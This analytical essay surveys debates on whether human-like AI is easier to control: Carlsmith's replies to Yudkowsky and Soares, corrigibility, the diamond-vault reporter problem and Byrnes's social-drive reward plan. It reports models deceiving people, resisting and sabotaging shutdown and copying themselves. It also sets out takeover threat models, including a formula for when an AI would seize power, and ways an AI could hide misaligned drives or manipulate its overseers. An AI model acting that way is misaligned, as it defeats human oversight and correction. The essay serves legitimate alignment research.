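This definition is useful to someone who cares about what an AI does, but it needs a qualification. People expect a calculator to multiply four-digit numbers without a mistake, and it does, but that doesn't make the calculator human-like. A system can meet people's expectations just because they have learned what to expect from it. The definition makes more sense if being human-like means applying a concept such as "honest" to new cases as people would. Carlsmith says something close to this in a footnote, calling motivations human-like if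 they are structured by human-like concepts. By that standard, an AI that wanted only paperclips would have a human-like motivation if its concept of a paperclip matched ours.

It is also hard to know whether a system meets the definition. Carlsmith imagines one AI that values honesty and another that values "schmonesty". The two behave the same way in every training and test case but differently in some others, so those tests can't be used to determine which value an AI has.

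More testing helps predict a model's behavior only in cases like those tested. If a model departs from expectations with probability *p* on each independent test, it passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 3,000, this is about 5%. After 3,000 passes, we can therefore be fairly confident that *p* is below 0.001, but only for situations drawn in the same way as the tests. KataGo, for example, had won huge numbers of games before anyone tried the ring trick.

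*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that language models, including Centaur, no longer consistently matched people's moral judgements when the researchers made small changes to the wording of the scenarios. Emergent misalignment surprised the researchers who discovered it.

Carlsmith accepts that unfamiliar motives are harder to predict, but points out that two honest people may also disagree about strange hypothetical cases, and that the difference between honesty and schmonesty may never matter in practice. That is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfect agreement, but researchers still need evidence about untested cases. If they found that a model decided what counts as a lie by the same steps as people, they would have a reason to expect it to agree with people in those cases. Without such evidence, they would need some other understanding of how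 the model generalises.

### Assuming the rest of a human mind

Human abilities tend to come together. Someone who can explain a theorem clearly can nearly always count the mugs in a photograph, remember what you said yesterday and notice when a question makes no sense. So when we hear fluent speech, we assume the speaker has the rest of a human mind. ELIZA's users assumed this about a program that replied using a few templates. We have much better grounds for crediting today's models with abilities, but those abilities still don't always come together as they do in people, as the failures in Humanity's First Exam illustrate.

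Thinking of an AI as a person also affects judgements about its motives. Suppose an AI agent deletes the wrong file and writes a convincing apology. The same apology from a person would be reassuring because they would probably remember the mistake, feel embarrassed and take more care next time. If the agent's weights stay the same and it keeps no record of the conversation, it is just as likely to delete the wrong file tomorrow, even if its apology accurately described what went wrong.

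Refusing to attribute anything to a machine leads to bad predictions too. Attributing the goal of winning to a chess engine helps predict its moves in positions nobody has seen. Someone who says that the engine only manipulates numbers, and so can't be trying to win, will be unprepared for its attack. But if we also attribute a fear of losing to the engine, we will expect it to become cautious or careless under pressure, as people do, and we will be wrong if it calculates the same way whatever is at stake.

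## Whether likeness to people makes advanced AI easier to control

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would wipe out humanity if developers built it with anything like current methods. Much of their case depends on the AI wanting strange things. Carlsmith sets out this part of it in four steps:

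1. Training with anything like current methods gives an AI a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high scores.
2. What an AI with such drives most wants is a world that people would consider worthless.
3. A superintelligence could get what it most wants, because it could take over the world and reshape it.
4. So if developers build a superintelligence this way, it will take over and create a worthless world.

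### Evidence for strange drives

Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training to natural selection. Selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it gave them an appetite for sex and rich food, which led to children in the ancestral environment. After people invented condoms and ice cream, they could satisfy the same appetites without having more children. The appetites had always differed from what selection favoured, and new technology revealed the difference without anyone trying to deceive natural selection.

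Carlsmith thinks the comparison between AI training and human evolution is weaker than it looks. Pretraining gives a model concepts such as honesty before developers try to make it honest, and developers can search for unwanted motives. Someone who could have tested our ancestors in unusual situations would soon have found that they didn't value reproduction for its own sake.

By November 2025, when Carlsmith was writing, models had deceived people, resisted shutdown and tried to copy themselves to other computers. They had mostly done so for reasons people can recognise, such as being helpful, preventing harm or finishing a task, though some may have valued survival or power for its own sake. Carlsmith had not seen a model go rogue in pursuit of a strange long-term goal, but he warned that this could change fast.

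Some of these cases are also open to other explanations. Palisade Research reported that a model had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, and noted that the researcher Steve Omohundro had predicted such behaviour in 2008. A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* says that Neel Nanda then investigated and found that the models were basically confused about what they were supposed to do.

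Carlsmith also complains that pessimists treat a model's bad behaviour in new situations as evidence that AI is hard to control, but don't treat good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. Some of this unevenness is reasonable. Suppose an AI with strange drives behaves well in 95% of new situations, and one with familiar drives in 99%. One bad result then multiplies the odds that an AI has strange drives by 5, while one good result divides them by only about 1.04. But enough good results can cancel a bad one, and in this example it takes about 39.

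A commenter on the essay argues that an AI that cares only about its reward will behave well for as long as its developers can control it. If AIs with strange drives and AIs with familiar ones behave equally well until they are powerful enough to escape, we cannot use their good behaviour before then to tell which kind we have.

### Refusing harm and shaping the future

Carlsmith's main objection would hold even if AIs did have strange drives. It starts from Yudkowsky's distinction between two kinds of AI that developers could aim to build. A sovereign AI would have values so good that people could let it shape the whole future without being able to correct it. A corrigible AI would follow instructions and accept correction or shutdown even if its aims were imperfect.

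Carlsmith accepts that current methods couldn't produce a safe sovereign AI, because pursuing even slightly wrong values to the extreme could leave out nearly everything people care about. But a corrigible AI has to recognise and reject harmful actions, which doesn't require knowing what the best possible future is. Carlsmith compares this to recognising cats in unfamiliar photographs, whereas shaping the future is more like producing the most catlike picture possible.

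A small error matters much more in the second task. Suppose a classifier gives an extremely high score to one in every 10,000 pictures that don't show a cat. It will rarely mislead someone sorting ordinary photographs. But if someone searches a million pictures without cats for the highest score, about a hundred of them will have extremely high scores by mistake.

Refusing to do something also differs from trying to minimise it. An AI that wanted as few lies in the world as possible might lie today to prevent five lies tomorrow, or seize power to stop people lying. An AI that rejects lying checks whether its current action is a lie and refuses if it is, even if refusing means it will tell five lies later. Its rule therefore gives it no reason to seek power.

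Companies will still want AIs that pursue results over years. Carlsmith suggests that such an AI could do this because someone told it to, without caring about the results for their own sake. The same person could also tell it not to break the law or resist shutdown. He also sees little commercial demand for an AI that tries to optimise every galaxy for the rest of time.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that among an AI's many drives, at least one will probably be open-ended, so the AI will always want a little more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that wanting what power would bring isn't enough to make an AI try to take over. It also matters how much the AI dislikes the means, how much it would lose by failing, and how content it is with what it can get by behaving well. As a rough formula, it will try if

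*p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L* − *M* > *B*

where *p* is its chance of success, *G* the gain from success, *L* the loss from failure, *M* its dislike of the means, and *B* the value of its best acceptable option. If *G* and *L* are both 10, *M* is 3 and *B* is 2, the left side is 6.8 when *p* is 99%, so the AI tries to take over. When *p* is 60%, the left side is −1, and it doesn't. An open-ended drive makes *G* positive, but restrictions on what the AI can do may keep *p* low. Carlsmith expects this to be feasible for AIs of intermediate ability, which he hopes will help people make later ones safe.

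An AI could have alien motives and still be safe. Strange motives imply that it will behave oddly in some possible situations, but they lead to catastrophe only if the AI actually meets such a situation and responds by seizing power. Carlsmith says he has seen no good argument that slightly wrong rules for refusing harm would probably lead to catastrophe.

### Where Carlsmith's reply is vulnerable

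Carlsmith concedes that strangeness makes an AI's behaviour in new situations harder to foresee. He also lists several ways in which rules against harm could fail:

- An AI that may not lie could find a way to take power by misleading people without technically lying. Researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem.
- If the rule has too little weight, the AI will break it when the stakes are high. If it has too much, the AI may become so anxious to avoid any chance of lying that it is useless.
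- An AI that won't lie could build another AI that will.
- A better theory of the world could replace the concepts in which the AI had understood the rule, much as quantum mechanics replaced Newton's.

These problems could arise even if an AI's moral rules were thoroughly human. If it had enough routes to power to choose from, it might find one that broke none of the rules. Likeness to people makes the rules easier to predict, but doesn't make them sufficient to control the AI.

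Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the comparison with image classifiers that today's AIs only occasionally meet situations radically unlike their training, but a superintelligence would meet them constantly because it would have more options. Carlsmith accepts that this could happen but thinks developers might avoid it. They could increase an AI's abilities only while it has no chance to seize power, then test it thoroughly at its new level before giving it important work. They could also keep training it on a random sample of its real tasks. If the AI can't tell which tasks are in the sample, the tasks outside the sample aren't unfamiliar to it.

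In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky also denies that the book's argument depends on developers narrowly missing the right values, saying current methods are too crude to get that close. An AI's goals may look roughly right during training, he says, but the outcome that best satisfies them outside training will be very different from what developers hoped. This is a stronger argument against a sovereign AI than against a corrigible one, whose good behaviour doesn't depend on its favourite outcome being good.

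*“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, in the book's online supplement, addresses corrigibility more directly. It starts with an old joke about a man who is glad he dislikes spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and he can't bear it. The joke works because if he liked spinach, there would be nothing wrong with eating it. A pill that made someone want to murder people is different, since the murders would still be bad. Someone who cares about other people's lives therefore has a reason to refuse the pill, and an AI that cares about an outcome has a similar reason to refuse a change to its goals.

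This argument seems right for an AI that cares about outcomes. It is weaker against Carlsmith's proposal, in which the AI judges an action only by whether it follows its instructions now, even if the action is to let someone change the AI. But that AI may be in the middle of a ten-year task, and any change could prevent it from finishing.

Max Harms, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, would remove the conflict by designing an AI that defers entirely to its operators, has no views about how the world should be and doesn't mind being shut down, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him. Harms expects any preference besides deference, even a good one, to become distorted as an AI improves itself. On this view, making an AI care about what people care about would make it more dangerous.

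### The dilemma of human-like AI

According to another argument, advanced AI is dangerous whether or not it is like us. The argument concerns an AI that can do almost any task as well as a competent person. If it works internally as people do, developers can copy it, enlarge it and speed it up, so AI may become vastly more capable very quickly. If it doesn't, developers can't use their familiarity with human minds to understand what it is trying to do, which makes it hard to give it the right aims. Working as people do here means having the same sources of ability, which doesn't require anger, confirmation bias or being slow at arithmetic.

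A thousand copies of a human-like researcher, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, could do 100,000 years of thinking in one year. If one of them found a productive way of thinking, the others could copy it. They could also put several lifetimes of thought into one question and learn from how their approach turned out.

Progress might still be slower than these figures suggest. If a fifth of a project's time goes on experiments that nobody can hurry, making the rest a hundred times faster speeds up the project by only

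1 / (0.2 + 0.8 / 100) ≈ 4.8

But the bigger weakness is that developers can copy and speed up any program. OpenAI ran 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem without needing to know whether they thought like mathematicians. Likeness to people gives some extra reason to expect fast progress, since we know that human thinking can produce new science and can imagine simple improvements to it, such as a larger memory. But making AI unlike people wouldn't protect against rapid progress, so that danger gives little reason to avoid making AI human-like.

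There is a stronger case that an unfamiliar AI would be hard to understand. People couldn't predict it by imagining themselves in its place, and patterns they had learned from its behaviour might no longer hold when it started using its abilities in a new way.

People don't always need to understand the thinking behind a result. Mathematicians could rely on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis if independent programs had checked it, whatever thinking led to it. Contracts and laws can also make strangers predictable. But these methods work only where people can state what they want and check whether they got it, and many important requests, such as "give me honest advice", are hard to check.

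Most AIs will probably resemble people in some respects and not in others, and each kind of likeness affects control differently. Human-like concepts would help an AI understand an instruction as its author meant it, even if it carried it out in unfamiliar steps. If an AI worked in human-like steps but lacked human-like motives, people could understand its plans more easily, but the plans wouldn't necessarily be good.

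Yudkowsky doubts that partial likeness would be enough. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the blogger Scott Alexander asks why an AI wouldn't internalise ethical prohibitions, as most children do. Yudkowsky answers that many things would go wrong at once, and that having "one or even three" of them go exactly as they do in children would not save us. This is plausible if a child's conscience depends on many parts working together. Carlsmith's reply suggests that a corrigible AI may need fewer of those parts than a good person does.

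### The diamond in the vault

An AI may have learned something important that its developers can't get it to report. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, illustrates this problem with an AI that controls the machinery of a vault containing a diamond. The AI predicts what the vault's camera would show after each possible series of actions, and people choose a series whose predicted video shows the diamond safely in place.

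Suppose one series of actions lets a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video looks as if the diamond is still there. To predict the video correctly, the AI probably has to represent the theft somewhere in its internal states, but the people see only the video.

Developers could train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that reads the AI's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They would train it on cases where they were sure of the answer. But two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases: a translator, which reports what the AI's internal states represent, and a simulator, which works out what a person watching the video of the vault would believe and reports that.

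| What happened | What the camera shows | Translator's answer | Simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stayed | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief took it and left a picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can stage some thefts of the last kind and train the reporter on them. That would rule out a reporter that simulates a naive viewer, but not one that simulates an expert who knows all the staged tricks. A reporter simulating the expert would still give the wrong answer whenever a trick was too subtle for the expert.

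How closely an AI's representations resemble people's affects which kind of reporter is likely to emerge from training. If the AI already represents the diamond as an object with a location, a translator only has to find that information. If the AI represents the vault as a vast number of interacting atoms, the translator also has to work out which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond in a vault, and simulating the viewer might be simpler. The natural abstraction hypothesis gives some hope that AIs will represent diamonds as people do, since many kinds of mind might find it useful to represent solid objects, but it gives less hope for concepts such as consent.

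### Options that people have no concepts for

*What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* considers an AI whose options don't fit our concepts at all. People can't give examples of options they couldn't imagine, so Conitzer instead imagines humans who serve ants and try to do what the ants themselves want.

In one version, the humans spear anteaters and build bridges for the ants, but they never study disease, so they can't help when colonies start to die. In another, they enjoy killing anteaters so much that they farm them and release them beside the colonies. The ants couldn't have ruled this out, because they have no concept of a farm.

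Tighter limits prevent such disasters but also rule out most of the help humans could give. If humans may take only actions that ants can recognise, they lead infected ants away from the colony but may not develop a cure for the fungus. If they may do anything except alter the ant hill, they spread across the galaxy to protect it, and the ants stay on Earth even if they might have liked to travel. In the last version, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand, and decides that some of them would like to travel at nearly the speed of light.

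Conitzer finds none of these arrangements completely satisfactory, and he suspects that many researchers who work on controlling superintelligence really have a more modest AI in mind. Language and science let people keep learning, so we might avoid being to a superintelligence what ants are to us. Conitzer doubts that we can count on this, since we still have little intuitive understanding of quantum physics a century after its discovery. His argument applies much more strongly to an AI as far above us as we are above ants than to the intermediate systems Carlsmith hopes to use.

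The humans in this story fail because they have to extend the ants' concepts to cases no ant has considered, and it isn't clear that any extension would be the ants' own. The problem isn't that they misunderstand what ants mean by "food" or "colony".

### AIs that do human-like philosophy

Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* discusses this problem of extending concepts. Much of philosophy is deciding how a concept applies to an unusual case. Philosophers compare their judgements about particular cases with general principles and revise one or the other until they fit together.

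His example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People who start with similar moral views can extend them to this question in different ways, and there may be no objectively correct way to do it. They may still want an AI to extend their views as they would on reflection. Teaching it to do so could be more like bringing up a child in a culture than teaching mathematics.

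Carlsmith distinguishes being able to do this kind of philosophy from being disposed to do it. A superintelligence could almost certainly work out how people would extend their concepts. The harder part is ensuring that it extends them as people would in its own decisions.

Many philosophical mistakes would do little harm, and it takes no subtle philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or secretly copy itself to another computer. Manipulation is harder to judge. Suppose an AI can predict that a person will choose A if it describes the options one way and B if it describes them another way. It can't avoid the problem by asking the person which description to use, because the wording of that question may also determine the answer. In other cases, the person may have no time to answer or be unable to understand the situation.

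Carlsmith therefore thinks that preventing manipulation may require much more likeness to people than other kinds of safety do, both in an AI's initial concept of manipulation and in how it extends that concept. Where possible, he would postpone such problems by having developers first build AIs that don't go rogue, then use their help to make later ones more human-like. But developers can't postpone the problem of manipulation, because the first AIs would already be able to manipulate the people they were helping.

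A corrigible AI is safe partly because people can notice what is wrong with it and correct it. If it influences what they notice and want, they may never correct it. This is a serious exception to the argument that a corrigible AI can be alien.

Carlsmith suggests training AIs on good examples of people extending concepts to hard cases they actually face. Such examples may be more useful than academic arguments. Researchers could also let an AI reflect on its values, or even modify them, in a contained setting and see what it concludes. Those conclusions would be difficult to judge because moral judgements, unlike forecasts, can't be checked against events. People also disagree about ethics, so developers would have to decide whose way of reasoning the AI should follow.

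### Would human-like motives be safe?

An AI could apply the concept of honesty exactly as we do without sharing our ambition, jealousy or fear of death. Giving it human motives would bring its own dangers.

Likeness to people may not make advanced AI easier to control, because people aren't corrigible. As Carlsmith notes, they generally resist being killed or brainwashed. An AI with the same attitude would resist shutdown and changes to its values, even if it was otherwise kind. A person who was confined, constantly tested and at risk of deletion might also come to resent it, so an AI with an ordinary person's motives might behave worse under those conditions than the person does in everyday life.

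People aren't currently trying to wipe out humanity, but none of them has a superintelligence's power. Even a powerful ruler needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and has to worry about rivals. An AI that didn't need human help would lack these restraints. Carlsmith also observes that the usual arguments for why slightly wrong values are dangerous apply to people too, since any two people's values differ slightly. This could mean either that the arguments overstate the danger or that we should be more worried about people.

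Many human rulers have abused great power, but people who win it are often unusually ambitious to begin with, so their behaviour doesn't show what power would do to an average person. Lee Kuan Yew held great power in Singapore for 30 years, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks he remained "pretty sane and humble", though Byrnes acknowledges that even Lee's power wasn't absolute.

However, an AI wouldn't have to copy an average person. Carlsmith thinks current AI personas may already be closer to some ideals of human virtue than many people are. Developers might also be able to choose which human motives to include.

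### Byrnes's human-like social drives

Byrnes has worked for years on how to make that selection. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he assumes that someone has built an AI that learns as the human brain does, and that attempts to stop or pause such research have failed. The AI pursues whatever its reward function scores highly, and at first it is a "ruthless sociopath" that will lie and cheat to get it. He then asks what the reward function should contain.

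His reason for looking to people is that if they can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs can probably do so too. If people can't, the future will be bad whatever the AIs are like. He would not copy all human drives, since nobody needs an AI with bloodlust or teenage angst. He concentrates on two:

- **Sympathy reward** makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering.
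- **Approval reward** makes it pleasant to think that a friend feels good about you. In people, Byrnes argues, it develops into pride, a self-image and a wish to follow social norms.

Sympathy alone could lead an AI to strap everyone to a table and give them heroin, because that would make them feel good. Approval reward should restrain it by making it want to be the kind of AI that respects people's wishes. But an AI that simply wanted approval might flatter people, or alter their brains so that they admired it.

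Byrnes therefore pays close attention to how people come to take pride in something. Bob might become a proud wine expert because people he admires like wine. Or he might love wine first, come to admire others who love it too, and then take pride in being like them.

Byrnes thinks the second route is more promising for AI. If an AI wants the approval of a man called Hugh, it is likely to learn to seem honest, because it succeeds whenever Hugh expresses approval, whether or not it has been honest. If it instead starts with a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding, it may come to admire people who explain things truthfully and take pride in doing so itself. Byrnes believes his own scrupulous honesty developed this way. He would like such an AI to work out how to protect the world from dangerous superintelligence and tell people its conclusions, even unwelcome ones.

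One of several unsolved problems with the plan is how to make the AI sympathise with the right things. If its sympathy is too narrow, it may care as little about people as people do about bacteria, and if it is too broad, it may spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

Byrnes also worries that people are honest only because they might get caught. If so, an AI that could never be caught would have no reason to be honest. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines being found out and feeling ashamed. But he doesn't mind openly disagreeing with people who will think less of him for it, so he concludes that he mainly cares about living up to his self-image. People can also care what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them, even though they can't manipulate that opinion. He thinks motives like these could survive a great imbalance of power, but only if developers set them up correctly.

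The strength of each drive matters too. Overwhelming sympathy would make the AI pursue pleasure above all else, while very weak sympathy would have no effect. Byrnes infers that some range in between should be useful, but doesn't know where it is. That inference isn't certain, because an AI with intermediate sympathy could still behave well for years while slowly steering society towards putting people on heroin drips.

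It is also unclear when the AI's motives should stop changing. Byrnes explains in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that continued training can fit an AI's motives to its reward function so closely that they match the function's errors too. For example, if the reward depends on human feedback, the AI might kidnap people and force them to give good feedback. But if developers stop updating its motives, its understanding of the world will keep changing, and the concepts it learned to value may change in meaning.

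A sympathy reward can work only if the system that calculates it can detect when the AI is thinking about a person's happiness. Byrnes currently leans towards letting the AI learn about emotions by observing people, then finding and labelling the relevant concepts in its internal states. This is a version of the translation problem in the vault example, with happiness in place of the diamond.

Byrnes calls this his favourite plan. He expects it to fail but thinks the alternatives are worse. Human social drives produce both people who help others and people who harm them, so he next wants to learn how differences in the strength of these drives lead to different adult personalities.
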